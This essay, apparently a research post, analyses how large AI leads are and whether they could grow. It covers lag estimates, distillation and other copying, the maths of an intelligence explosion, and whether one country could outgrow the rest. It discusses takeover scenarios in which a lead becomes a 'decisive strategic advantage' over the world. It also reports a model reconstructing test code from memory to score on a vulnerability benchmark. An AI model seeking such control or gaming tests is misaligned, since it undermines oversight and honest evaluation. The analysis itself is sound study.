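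According to Epoch AI, American companies have made every model at the frontier of the general index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from 4 to 14. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the lag at six and a half months. A few weeks earlier, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* had reported an estimate that it could grow to nine. The best Chinese models are mostly open-weight, so measurements of the Chinese lag and the open-weight lag largely cover the same companies.

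| Followers | Measured on | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models | General index (Epoch AI) | January–May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Open-weight models | Cyber tests (AISI) | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight models | Cyber index (Barry) | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese models | General index (Epoch AI) | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Chinese models | Many tests (80,000 Hours) | December 2026 | 6.5 months |

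Stanford University's 2026 AI Index seems to contradict this. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero* (2026) quotes its conclusion that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March. But a small percentage lead can amount to several months. On Epoch's index, Kimi K2.6 scored only about 5% below GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out three days later, but it was at least five months behind. Stanford's researchers also found that the two countries had traded the lead several times since early 2025, which is inconsistent with Epoch's index. That part of the disagreement must come from which tests each group used.

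### Turnover at the top

OpenAI's GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and stayed at the top of Epoch AI's index for about a year. According to Epoch, the next-longest stay was o1's, at just over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, with a median stay of about seven weeks.

These figures are for individual models, so they overstate how quickly the lead passed between companies. For example, OpenAI's o1 replaced OpenAI's own o1-mini as the best reasoning model. Companies also release models more often now, which shortens each model's time at the top even if the same company keeps retaking the lead.

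The margins are small as well. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 166 points, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 164, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol 162. Two points is about seven weeks of progress at the recent rate. It isn't clear that either company was ahead, because the margin of error for a single model can be several points in either direction and Fable 5.1 was ahead of Astra on software engineering.

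If leading made a company improve faster than its closest rivals, we would expect longer stays at the top, not shorter ones. The turnover is some evidence against this effect among companies with similar resources, but we can infer little from it about a company with far fewer.

### How rivals learn from each other

Rivals have many ways to learn, including from the methods that companies still publish. A 2024 DeepSeek paper described GRPO, a way to do reinforcement learning that needs fewer computing resources, and its competitor Alibaba later used GRPO to train its Qwen3 models. The leaders also learn from others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that the largest companies follow the academic literature and can copy smaller companies, especially those that release their weights.

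A developer can start from another developer's finished model if its weights have been released. DeepSeek did this in January 2025, when it trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on the outputs of its own reasoning model, R1. The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on a hard mathematics test, compared with 79.8% for R1. A small model can't hold everything a large one has learned, and the smallest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 28.9%.

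People take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and one of them, Tom Brown, was first author on the GPT-3 paper. The company's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, which had led for a year. Meta hired many researchers from its rivals in 2025, and its Muse Spark model scored 155.1 on Epoch's index the following April, about two months behind the frontier. But Meta also had enormous computing power, so the hiring explains only part of that result.

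Companies can also train on a rival's outputs without its permission. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of doing this with Claude. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* gives Anthropic's counts of over 3.4 million exchanges for Moonshot and over 13 million for MiniMax. According to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, by September the largest campaign was Alibaba's, with 151 million exchanges. Several Chinese companies dispute that their progress depends on such copying.

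How much this distillation helps is uncertain. The Epoch newsletter weakly suggests that it lets a developer reach similar abilities with several times less computing power. Beren (2026), who works at Zyphra, an AI company that uses distillation itself, is more sceptical. In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, he says that the copied data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come afterwards, from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Both views could be right, because a good starting point can save a lot of expensive trial and error.

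ChinaTalk also reports that leading companies pay high prices for new training data and practice environments, which the suppliers often sell to others months later for much less. A follower that waits can get the same training more cheaply.

Outright theft is harder to document. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking confidential files about the chips and software that Google used to train AI. There seems to be no confirmed public case of a rival stealing the weights of a leading model. People also disagree about what counts as theft. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, discussed reports of "distillation attacks" in her testimony to a Senate hearing on the theft of American innovation, though distillation uses a model's answers and doesn't give access to its weights.

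Sometimes a rival needs only to know that something works. The Epoch newsletter compares this to the four-minute mile, which other runners soon managed after the first one had. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release and with little public information. DeepSeek was not the only company to follow o1 within months, and Epoch's rough estimates suggest that it trained R1 with about a tenth of the computing power behind o1. Copying had been slower before that. It took over a year for an open model, Meta's Llama 3 405B, to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*

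A follower that learned exactly how a new model worked on the day of its release would still lag, because it would have to train its own, which might take three months. A six-month lag would then leave only about three months for working out what the leader did and testing it.

### What keeps a lead in place

A company can slow the copying by not releasing a model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find software flaws and build complete attacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Anthropic's researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that those defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities before attackers had a similar model.

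On one test, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, released in August, lagged Mythos Preview by only about four months. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts to attack Google's Chrome browser, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Anthropic ran the comparison and competes with Zhipu, but the American government's testing centre, CAISI, also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks.

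A company can also hold back some of a model's abilities. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers got access to its full cyber abilities. Rivals can't train on answers that the public version refuses to give, so holding a model back can help preserve a lead as well as hide it. ChinaTalk estimates that if American companies waited an extra six months to release their models, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of fresh models to learn from.

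Leading companies also keep their methods secret and hide most of their models' reasoning. OpenAI says its testers' success at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that similar measures cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. The measures protect some skills better than others. When a model writes software, for example, the customer sees the code and the sequence of actions, so a rival can train on both and run the code to check it without seeing the reasoning.

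Computing power is much harder to copy than a method. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank whose work ChinaTalk describes, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much as Chinese ones. From how capability has grown with computing power in the past, it calculates that this alone should put the American developers about 13 months ahead. It thinks distillation lets the Chinese developers close about half of that gap.

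Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months in this estimate. We would then expect a developer with a quarter of the leader's computing power to lag by six and a half months, but Chinese companies lag by that much with only a sixteenth. The calculation is rough, and some of the gains it attributes to distillation may come from other kinds of copying or from Chinese companies' own efficiency. But it suggests that diffusion has roughly halved the lag.

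American export controls help to preserve the difference by restricting sales of the best chips to China, but they are imperfect. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a pattern that Epoch considers consistent with smuggling. Chinese companies have also rented chips in other Asian countries. Tom's Hardware reports that the American government has tightened the rules on such rentals, and that Zhipu has reportedly delayed releases as a result.

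Chinese chips are improving but still behind. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data constantly, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that Huawei's newer system for linking chips has less than half the bandwidth of Nvidia's. According to the Epoch newsletter, smaller developers probably can't fully make up for a tenfold disadvantage in computing power, and they are unlikely to find better methods faster than the leaders because most research at AI companies consists of experiments that also need computing power.

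### What public scores leave out

All of these lags are based on release dates, but companies have their models before they release them. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and releases it in April, and a follower finishes an equally good one in August and releases it immediately. The public lag is four months, but the real lag is seven. If the follower had also waited three months, both lags would be seven months.

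ChinaTalk argues that OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models internal for months, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. It adds two months to the American lead to account for this, for a total of about nine months. This is one writer's estimate, and outsiders can't check it. The part of the lead that comes from unreleased models matters most for an intelligence explosion, because a company can use an unreleased model in its own research while its rivals can't use it at all.

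Public benchmarks can also make followers look better than they are. A developer that knows the test can tune its model to do well on it without making the model much better at anything else. Edwards and Emberson note that open models tend to be further behind closed ones on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for public benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs.

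A model may have already seen the answers to a test. The security company Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed the original code from memory, which helped it spot the change. Irregular had seen closed models do this too, so memory inflates the scores of both open and closed models, and it is not clear which gain more.

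Some errors make followers look worse than they are. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models it tested. People who run private benchmarks often use open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret. Those companies may run the models less well than the models' developers do, which could explain part of the extra lag on private tests.

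## What happens to a lead when AI does the research

With human researchers, a lead in knowledge grows by itself only if φ is above 1, and the record of national economies suggests that φ is below 1. Unlike a country, an AI company might be able to double its supply of researchers by making a discovery, because if its software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. The number of researchers then grows with knowledge, so a lead can widen at values of φ that would make a lead between countries shrink.

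### Research that produces more researchers

Suppose a company has a fixed stock of chips and AI systems that can do everything its human researchers do. Let S be its software efficiency, the amount of AI work it gets from those chips. Research effort is then proportional to S. By the definition of r, S is proportional to cumulative research effort raised to the power r.

To double S, the company has to multiply its cumulative effort by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the company has twice as many researchers each time, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. If r is 1, the two effects cancel and S doubles at regular intervals. Doublings get faster if r is above 1 and slower if r is below 1.

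With a fixed number of researchers, the same r corresponds to φ = 1 − 1/r, which is below 1 however large r is. An r of 1.5 gives a φ of 0.33, and an r of 10 gives 0.9. So the finding that φ is below 1 for national economies can't rule out an explosion in AI software.

The value of r was about 0.32 for the United States as a whole but about 5 for computer chips, so we can't infer its value for AI from the national figure. If software had the American r, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last.

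### A rival three months behind

If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes six months, each later doubling takes 79% as long as the one before, and the tenth takes about three weeks. In this example, a rival with the same chips and r starts three months after the leader and learns nothing from it.

| | Month | Leader's S | Follower's S | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower starts | 3.0 | 1.39 | 1 | 1.4 |
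| Leader's 3rd doubling | 14.5 | 8 | 4.6 | 1.8 |
| 5th doubling | 19.9 | 32 | 13.7 | 2.3 |
| 7th doubling | 23.3 | 128 | 36 | 3.5 |
| 10th doubling | 26.2 | 1,024 | 121 | 8.5 |

The follower stays three months behind, but the leader makes far more progress in three months at the end than at the beginning. The equation gives the leader infinite efficiency in month 29, so the equation must stop holding before then. If software can't improve beyond the leader's tenth doubling, the follower catches up three months after the leader reaches that limit. If the limit comes after the fifth doubling, the leader is never more than 2.3 times as efficient as the follower.

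Other values of r give very different results. In each case below, the first doubling takes six months and the rival starts three months late, when the leader is about 1.4 times ahead.

| r | φ at constant brains | Each doubling's length, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Lead at the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −0.25 | 119% | 148 months | 1.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 60 months | 1.4 |
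| 1.5 | 0.33 | 79% | 26 months | 8.5 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 63% | 16 months | 88 |

### Leaks and unequal computing power

A real follower would learn something from the leader. Suppose it does its own research and also closes a fixed share of the gap each month by copying, as in Nelson and Phelps's equation. If it closes 2% a month, the lead at the leader's tenth doubling is about 3.6 instead of 8.5. If it closes 10%, the lead shrinks to about 1.15 by month 20, then grows again to about 1.24.

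The lead grows again because the leader keeps speeding up and the copying doesn't. When r is 1.5, a small lead shrinks only while the copying rate is more than a third of the leader's growth rate. At the start the leader grows at about 10% a month, so the follower needs a copying rate of a little over 3% a month. By the tenth doubling the leader grows at about 100% a month, and the follower needs about 35%. Steady leaks could therefore keep two companies close for most of an explosion but not near the end. A single theft of the leader's model and code would close the gap at any point, as long as the thief had the chips to run them.

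Differences in computing power matter even more than a head start of this size. Suppose two companies start at the same moment with the same software, but one has half the chips and so does everything half as fast. When the leader finishes its tenth doubling, the other company's software is only about 6 times as efficient as at the start, so it is behind by a factor of 170 and needs another 26 months to catch up. Having 10% fewer chips puts a company behind by a factor of about 7, which is nearly as bad as starting three months late.

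A company that starts late can also catch up if it has more chips. With 13% more chips than the leader, a company that starts three months late catches up just before the leader's tenth doubling.

The Institute for Progress estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. A developer with a sixteenth of the leader's chips would improve its software by only about 19% in the time the leader took to improve by a factor of 1,024, so it would depend almost entirely on copying. This calculation assumes that twice as many chips produce twice as much useful research, which probably overstates the leader's advantage.

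### Estimates of r

Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated r for the American economy and for five kinds of software.

| Field | Measure of research effort | r | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| American productivity | Spending divided by researchers' pay | 0.25 | Standard error 0.06 |
| Chess (the Stockfish program) | Tests run per day | 0.83 | Standard error 0.15 |
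| Linear programming | Authors of papers | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| Computer vision | Authors of papers | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | Authors of papers | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers (programs for logic puzzles) | Authors of papers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |

The ranges for the last four fields are 90% intervals. Only the SAT solver range lies entirely above 1, though the chess estimate isn't clearly below 1.

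Chess has the best data. Stockfish's developers record its playing strength in rating points, and a gain of about 99 points is equivalent to doubling the computer's speed. Erdil and colleagues had 255 such measurements from 2013 to 2024, and chose the parameter values that made this history most likely. But they measured effort by counting experiments rather than researchers, so their results may not show what would happen if the number of researchers rose and the number of experiments did not.

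The estimates for the four fields below chess in the table each rest on a single figure, the average speed of progress over several years. The method starts with a very wide range of possible values for r, from about 0.03 to 38, and uses that figure to narrow it. This is a reasonable way to use scarce data, but one figure can't show whether the model is right.

A quicker method divides the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. For Stockfish this gives 55% divided by 23%, or about 2.4, almost three times the more careful estimate. The method works only if efficiency and research effort have both been growing steadily for long enough.

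Erdil and colleagues also acknowledge that the American data prove little. They could not reject the possibility that the measured growth in research effort had no effect on productivity. They add that if computing power for experiments grew along with the number of researchers and helped produce the same progress, counting only the researchers would overestimate r. This is a serious problem for AI, where both have grown enormously.

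Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more confident in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They compared the rate of progress in AI software with the growth in the number of human researchers, found that software had probably improved faster, and concluded that r was probably above 1. They thought the first systems able to fully automate AI development might produce dramatically better ones within months, without more chips. But their comparison resembles the shortcut that failed for chess, and it has the same problem with computing power. Values of r somewhat above and somewhat below 1 both seem plausible for AI software.

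### Is computing power a bottleneck?

AI researchers need chips both to think of ideas and to test them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another.

Suppose researchers and computing power for experiments start out equally important, and a company gets 100 times as many researchers but no more computing power. If σ is 0.5, its research effort almost doubles, and no number of extra researchers would fully double it. If σ is 2.58, its research effort rises about 35-fold.

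When σ is below 1, research effort has a ceiling, so extra AI researchers eventually make no difference. An explosion then requires φ to be above 1, just as it does when the number of researchers is constant. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because if φ were above 1, human researchers could have set off an explosion by themselves. In this case, the national evidence that φ is below 1 becomes relevant again.

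One study estimated σ, which measures how easily computing power and staff can replace each other, from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper compared with staff, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This suggests that they could easily substitute one for the other, and it gave a σ of 2.58. But the leading models also got much bigger. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as big as the leading model, experiments became more expensive compared with staff. Counting experiments of that size instead of raw computing power gave a σ of about zero, which means that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

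So the same data support opposite conclusions, and the data are also poor. Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that 10% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to final training runs and 90% to experiments. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't affect the estimates of σ if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed, it could badly distort the second estimate.

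Forethought argues that better algorithms ease the bottleneck by reducing the compute each experiment needs, so a company can run more experiments on the same chips. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, this doesn't help, because better algorithms also make the leading AI model more powerful by the same factor. The number of experiments a company can run at close to that model's scale therefore stays the same.

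The disagreement is therefore largely about whether small experiments are good enough. If a company can trust results from models a thousandth of the size, it can run a thousand times as many tests. A fixed advantage doesn't change Whitfill and Wu's conditions for an explosion, but AI that kept getting better at learning from small tests would ease the bottleneck. There is little evidence yet on whether AI will keep improving in this way.

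Computing power could also limit training. Some algorithms help mainly when a company trains very large models. In an extreme example from Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms stop helping once their efficiency equals the amount of computing power used for training, so capability can't exceed the square of that amount. With 10 units of computing power, a company's capability reaches at most 100, however clever its AI researchers become. A new model may also take months to train, but by the end of the worked example, a doubling takes only three weeks. Forethought expects better algorithms to shorten training too, and some improvements don't require a new model.

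A binding bottleneck would also make starting first much less important, though owning more chips would still be valuable. With φ at 0.33 and research limited by experiments, a company's three-month lead over an equally equipped rival would shrink. If a company had twice as much computing power for experiments as its rival, its lead would settle at a factor of about 2.8 instead of growing without limit.

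### How much AI was speeding up research in 2026

So far we have assumed that the company's AI does all the research, but in 2026 people still do part of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models the transition. As AI improves, each chip does more research, and the share of tasks that only humans can do shrinks. The remaining human tasks limit how fast research can go. For example, if people did a tenth of the work and AI did the rest instantly, research would go at most ten times as fast.

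The question for 2026 is therefore how much research effort rises when AI gets better. Cunningham and colleagues multiply three quantities:

- r, the return to research
- the rise in research effort when AI becomes more capable
- the rise in capability when software becomes more efficient

If the product is above 1, progress speeds up without any more people or chips. They take r to be 1 because software efficiency and research effort both seem to have tripled each year. They also estimate that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. With these estimates, progress speeds up by itself if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15%.

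They compare this threshold with the productivity gains developers report. Anthropic's staff said in April 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI helped experienced programmers at all. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold.

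Doubling software efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%, compared with 100% in the worked example. With this smaller increase, r would have to be about 1.8 for progress to speed up by itself.

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a survey by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be only 2% to 4% per point over the same range. People are also poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, and in a 2025 experiment AI slowed experienced programmers down.

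But the threshold is as uncertain as the figure that falls below it. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates of software progress from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research effort triples each year, these imply an r from about 0.4 to 2.1. At the top of that range, the threshold falls to about 7% per point, and the self-reported 9% would exceed it. But if research effort has been growing faster than they assume, r is lower and the threshold is higher. They also estimate r with the shortcut that was wrong by a factor of three for chess. So the result is weak evidence that AI progress was not yet speeding up by itself in 2026, and we can infer little from it about 2027.

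Other figures from developers mostly show AI becoming more useful. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from using chatbots for short pieces of code to using agents that write whole files. Its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, since AI can produce many that nobody needs. Anthropic also compared its models' choices about what to do next in AI research with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 chose better than the humans half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power spent on AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, though it didn't say from what level.

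Results from tests by outsiders are less impressive. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, people had made 82 improvements that together sped up training 33-fold. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models a version from near the end of this series and up to $10,000 each to improve it, but they made only small contributions. Further improvement was already hard at that point, since human contributors had needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain, most of it on ideas that failed.

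AI might also improve only some parts of the work. If two processes each account for half the cost of training, making one free only doubles efficiency, because the other still has to be paid for. Cunningham and colleagues expect spurts of growth like this that end once the easy gains run out. A leader's extra advantage would then mostly disappear when its rivals had their own spurt a few months later.

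In a note for METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose. They say that the evidence for any particular bottleneck isn't overwhelming and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### Could a few months be decisive?

In chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked when a leading project would gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a large enough lead in technology and other resources to take control of the world. He compared the usual gap between rival projects, from a few months to a few years, with the length of the explosion. If the explosion takes days or weeks, the leader will probably finish before anyone else begins. If it takes many years, several projects will probably go through it together. For lengths in between, either outcome is possible.

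The worked example is one of these in-between cases, and it shows that two projects can overlap in time without staying close. The rival is in the explosion for 23 of the leader's 26 months, yet it falls behind by a factor of 8.5.

Progress would have to be much faster for Yudkowsky's seven-day lag to be decisive. With r at 1.5 and the same six-month first doubling, the leader is only about 26% ahead of a rival seven days late when it finishes its tenth doubling. The rival falls behind by a factor of 8 only after about 21 doublings, when the leader's software is two million times as efficient as at the start. If software can improve that much, seven days could be decisive. The lag could also become decisive sooner if r is much higher, or if the leader makes a discovery that its rival can't quickly repeat.

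Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader might not need such an abrupt explosion. He was answering people who expected AI to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with steady growth, many projects close together, and coalitions to restrain whoever got ahead. Suppose a 30-year lead in ordinary technology is enough for one country to dominate others. If technology advances 10 times as fast, a 3-year lead is enough, and if it advances 100 times as fast, a lead of about 4 months is enough. Kokotajlo thought a leader could stay that far ahead partly by hoarding its discoveries.

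The argument assumes that leaks don't speed up by the same factor, which is as uncertain for AI projects as it was for national economies. Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a key argument in his original post had an important flaw, and he offered an improved version. The original is therefore more useful for describing the possibility than as evidence for it.

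Paul Christiano gave the best-known case for smooth progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. Before anyone builds an AI that transforms research, he argued, someone will probably build a slightly worse one that is already very useful. Companies will invest heavily in it, so no project will get far ahead by finding something everyone else has overlooked. He thought human evolution was a misleading precedent, because evolution hadn't been selecting chimpanzees for the ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies try to make their systems useful.

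This is a good argument against a small team suddenly overtaking everyone, but it doesn't show that leads will stay small. Progress in the worked example is perfectly smooth, and smooth progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten compares it to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

A better reply seems to be that the leader has many competitors. If two rivals, each with as many chips as the leader and each three months behind, pooled their research from the start, they would catch up in month 6. This is optimistic, since they would duplicate some work and might not trust each other. But it shows how much a lead depends on rivals staying separate, at least while no company has most of the chips.

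An 8.5-fold lead in software may also be less overwhelming than it sounds. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that it corresponds to about 14 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a little less than the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. That difference is large, but a company that had it today could hardly take over the world. The same number of points might matter much more between systems far beyond human ability, since nobody has any experience with such systems.

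The leader also has to use its advantage before the rival catches up. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI can help to build better AI. In the worked example, that isn't enough by itself, because the rival gets the same help from its own AI three months later. To make the lead last, the company has to use it to get something its rival can't get by waiting, such as more chips. Three months is too short to build a large data centre, but it may be long enough to outbid the rival for existing computing power. Even 10% more computing power would be worth roughly as much as the original head start.

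## Whether one country or company could outgrow the rest

A country or company that led in AI software would still have to turn that lead into factories, robots and power stations, and others own most of the existing ones. In an August 2025 essay for Forethought, Tom Davidson asked whether the country ahead in AI could do this and outgrow all the others combined, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. He called the essay speculative and its conclusions tentative.

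### Why a larger economy might pull away

A rich country can't manufacture more people to do its work. If AI and robots could do everything that workers do, it could spend its output on more of them, and they would produce more output, which would pay for more still. Davidson thinks that growth would then keep speeding up as an economy got larger. His charts use this equation:

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

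Here Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. The country's growth rate is k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Suppose k is 0.01, one country starts with an output of 1 and another with 0.5, and they neither trade nor copy each other.

| Year | Leader's output | Leader's growth rate | Follower's output | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 0.50 | 2 |
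| 50 | 2 | 2% | 0.67 | 3 |
| 90 | 10 | 10% | 0.91 | 11 |
| 99 | 100 | 100% | 0.99 | 101 |

The follower stays 100 years behind the leader throughout. It reaches the leader's starting level in year 100, when the leader's output becomes infinite according to the equation.

Davidson gives a more realistic example of the same effect. A country with 50% more output than its rival is about 14 years ahead when both grow at 3% a year. If both eventually double their output every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much as its rival. Growth has to get about that fast before one country produces more than 99% of total output. He thinks it could get much faster, since machines might one day copy themselves in weeks, but he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

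The equation also ties growth to a country's total output rather than its output per person. In human economies, greater total output has not made large countries grow faster than small ones. The argument therefore holds only if AI replaces people in nearly all work, including physical work.

### Why the leader would need half the world's output

Countries trade with each other, and Davidson accepts that this changes which economies are competing. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it stopped trading while other countries continued to trade with each other, their combined economy would be three times its size and would outgrow it. If it kept trading, its share would probably stay about the same. It would have little leverage to bargain for a majority of world output, because it would fall behind without a deal. Davidson notes that trade hasn't given it a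 majority in the past hundred years.

A country or bloc with more than half of world output could stop trading and still outgrow everyone else, so it could refuse any deal that took away its advantage.

But a bare majority gives the leader less of an advantage than this suggests. In Davidson's equation, a leader that starts with 51% of the total has to grow about 2,400-fold before it produces 99%. A country that starts twice as large as everyone else combined has to grow only 98-fold. If growth hit a physical limit after the leader had grown a hundredfold, a leader that started with 51% would end up with about 84%.

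It is also doubtful that any country would get a majority. Davidson's figures of about 70% for the United States and two thirds for China rely on the eightfold rise he attributes to Britain. If the rise were instead threefold, as Britain's was between 1700 and 1870, the United States would reach only 50% and China 43%.

Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye (2026) get a far less dramatic result from a model of the world economy in *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power*. They represent transformative automation by making capital's share of income grow ten times as fast as it has recently. In 2100 the United States then has 25.3% of world output and China 16.9%. Capital flows to the country with the better technology, and the United States keeps a technological edge, though China catches up considerably. They call this American economic hegemony, but the US share is only half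 of what Davidson's argument requires.

Davidson finds it easier to imagine a group of allies producing a majority of world output. He puts the United States at about 25%, the European Union at 15%, Japan at 4%, Britain at 3%, Canada at 2% and Australia at 1.5%. That adds up to 50.5%, or slightly more with South Korea and a few others. These shares use market exchange rates. After adjusting for what money buys in each country, the same group has well under half.

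### Cutting off trade

No country can make everything it needs. The most advanced chips require machines from the Dutch company ASML, and Davidson imagines the United States having to rediscover everything ASML knows before it could make more chips. But he argues that if a break in trade cut every country's output to a third, a country that had produced most of the world's output would still do so. It might also threaten a break to get better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually. And if output were doubling every week, a few weeks of slower growth would be a small loss compared with the gain of dominance.

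This works only if the break cuts both sides' output by about the same proportion. Suppose the leader has 60% of world output. If its output falls to a third of what it was and everyone else's falls only to a half, the leader's share drops to 50%.

In Davidson's equation, an economy growing at 3% reaches infinite output in 33 years. Cutting its output to a third extends that to 100 years, which gives its rivals a long time to respond.

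Davidson also considers whether outgrowing the rest would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 out of 100 equally rich people could outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to start. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, or that its members might make binding promises with the help of AI. Some might accept the risk. The risk is smaller for a single country because its government can stop part of it from breaking away.

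That last point is convincing, but it doesn't help the alliance, where he thinks a majority is most plausible. By his figures, the United States would have almost exactly half of the alliance's output. It could leave the other members behind with the help of one small partner, so they would have good reason to be nervous about joining.

### Sales that teach the buyer

Davidson is least sure how to answer the objection that followers would copy the leader. Hiding software is already hard, and he thinks it unrealistic to keep other countries from ever obtaining a new chip or robot and taking it apart.

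The leader's own companies would also spread its technology, because doing so would be profitable. Suppose an American company sells an advanced machine to a German manufacturer. Both companies gain, but other German firms also learn something about making such machines without paying the United States for that knowledge. The sale raises American output while lowering America's share of future world output. A perfectly coordinated country could charge extra for the knowledge or forbid the sale, but companies competing for customers have no reason to do either.

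Davidson expects a great many such sales. AI that can do cognitive work but little physical work is most useful in combination with workers, machines and raw materials, and most of these are outside the United States. American AI systems would, for example, tell German workers how to use German factories to build better machines, including robots, and those robots would build the next generation in Germany. He therefore expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in AI. This would make the new technology very hard to contain.

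Germany might not keep the profits from its factories. If one American company had the only good AI, it could charge a monopoly price and take most of the gains. If several AI companies competed, the German firms might keep most of the gains. A commenter doubted this, because there would be few competitors and superintelligent systems would be good at coordinating their prices. Davidson pointed out that the German government could at least tax whatever was made there.

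Daniel Kokotajlo answered Davidson with the example of the colonies, where Europeans built many factories, mines and railways without giving up control. Davidson agreed that the comparison was chilling. It seems a fair warning about power, but it is weaker evidence that Germans could not learn from machines in their own factories.

To prevent all this, the American government would have to stop its AI companies from selling to much of the world. The companies would lose a lot of revenue, and their customers might turn to Chinese AI instead. Americans would be poorer in the short run, and many of them would object to shutting out other democracies for the sake of dominance.

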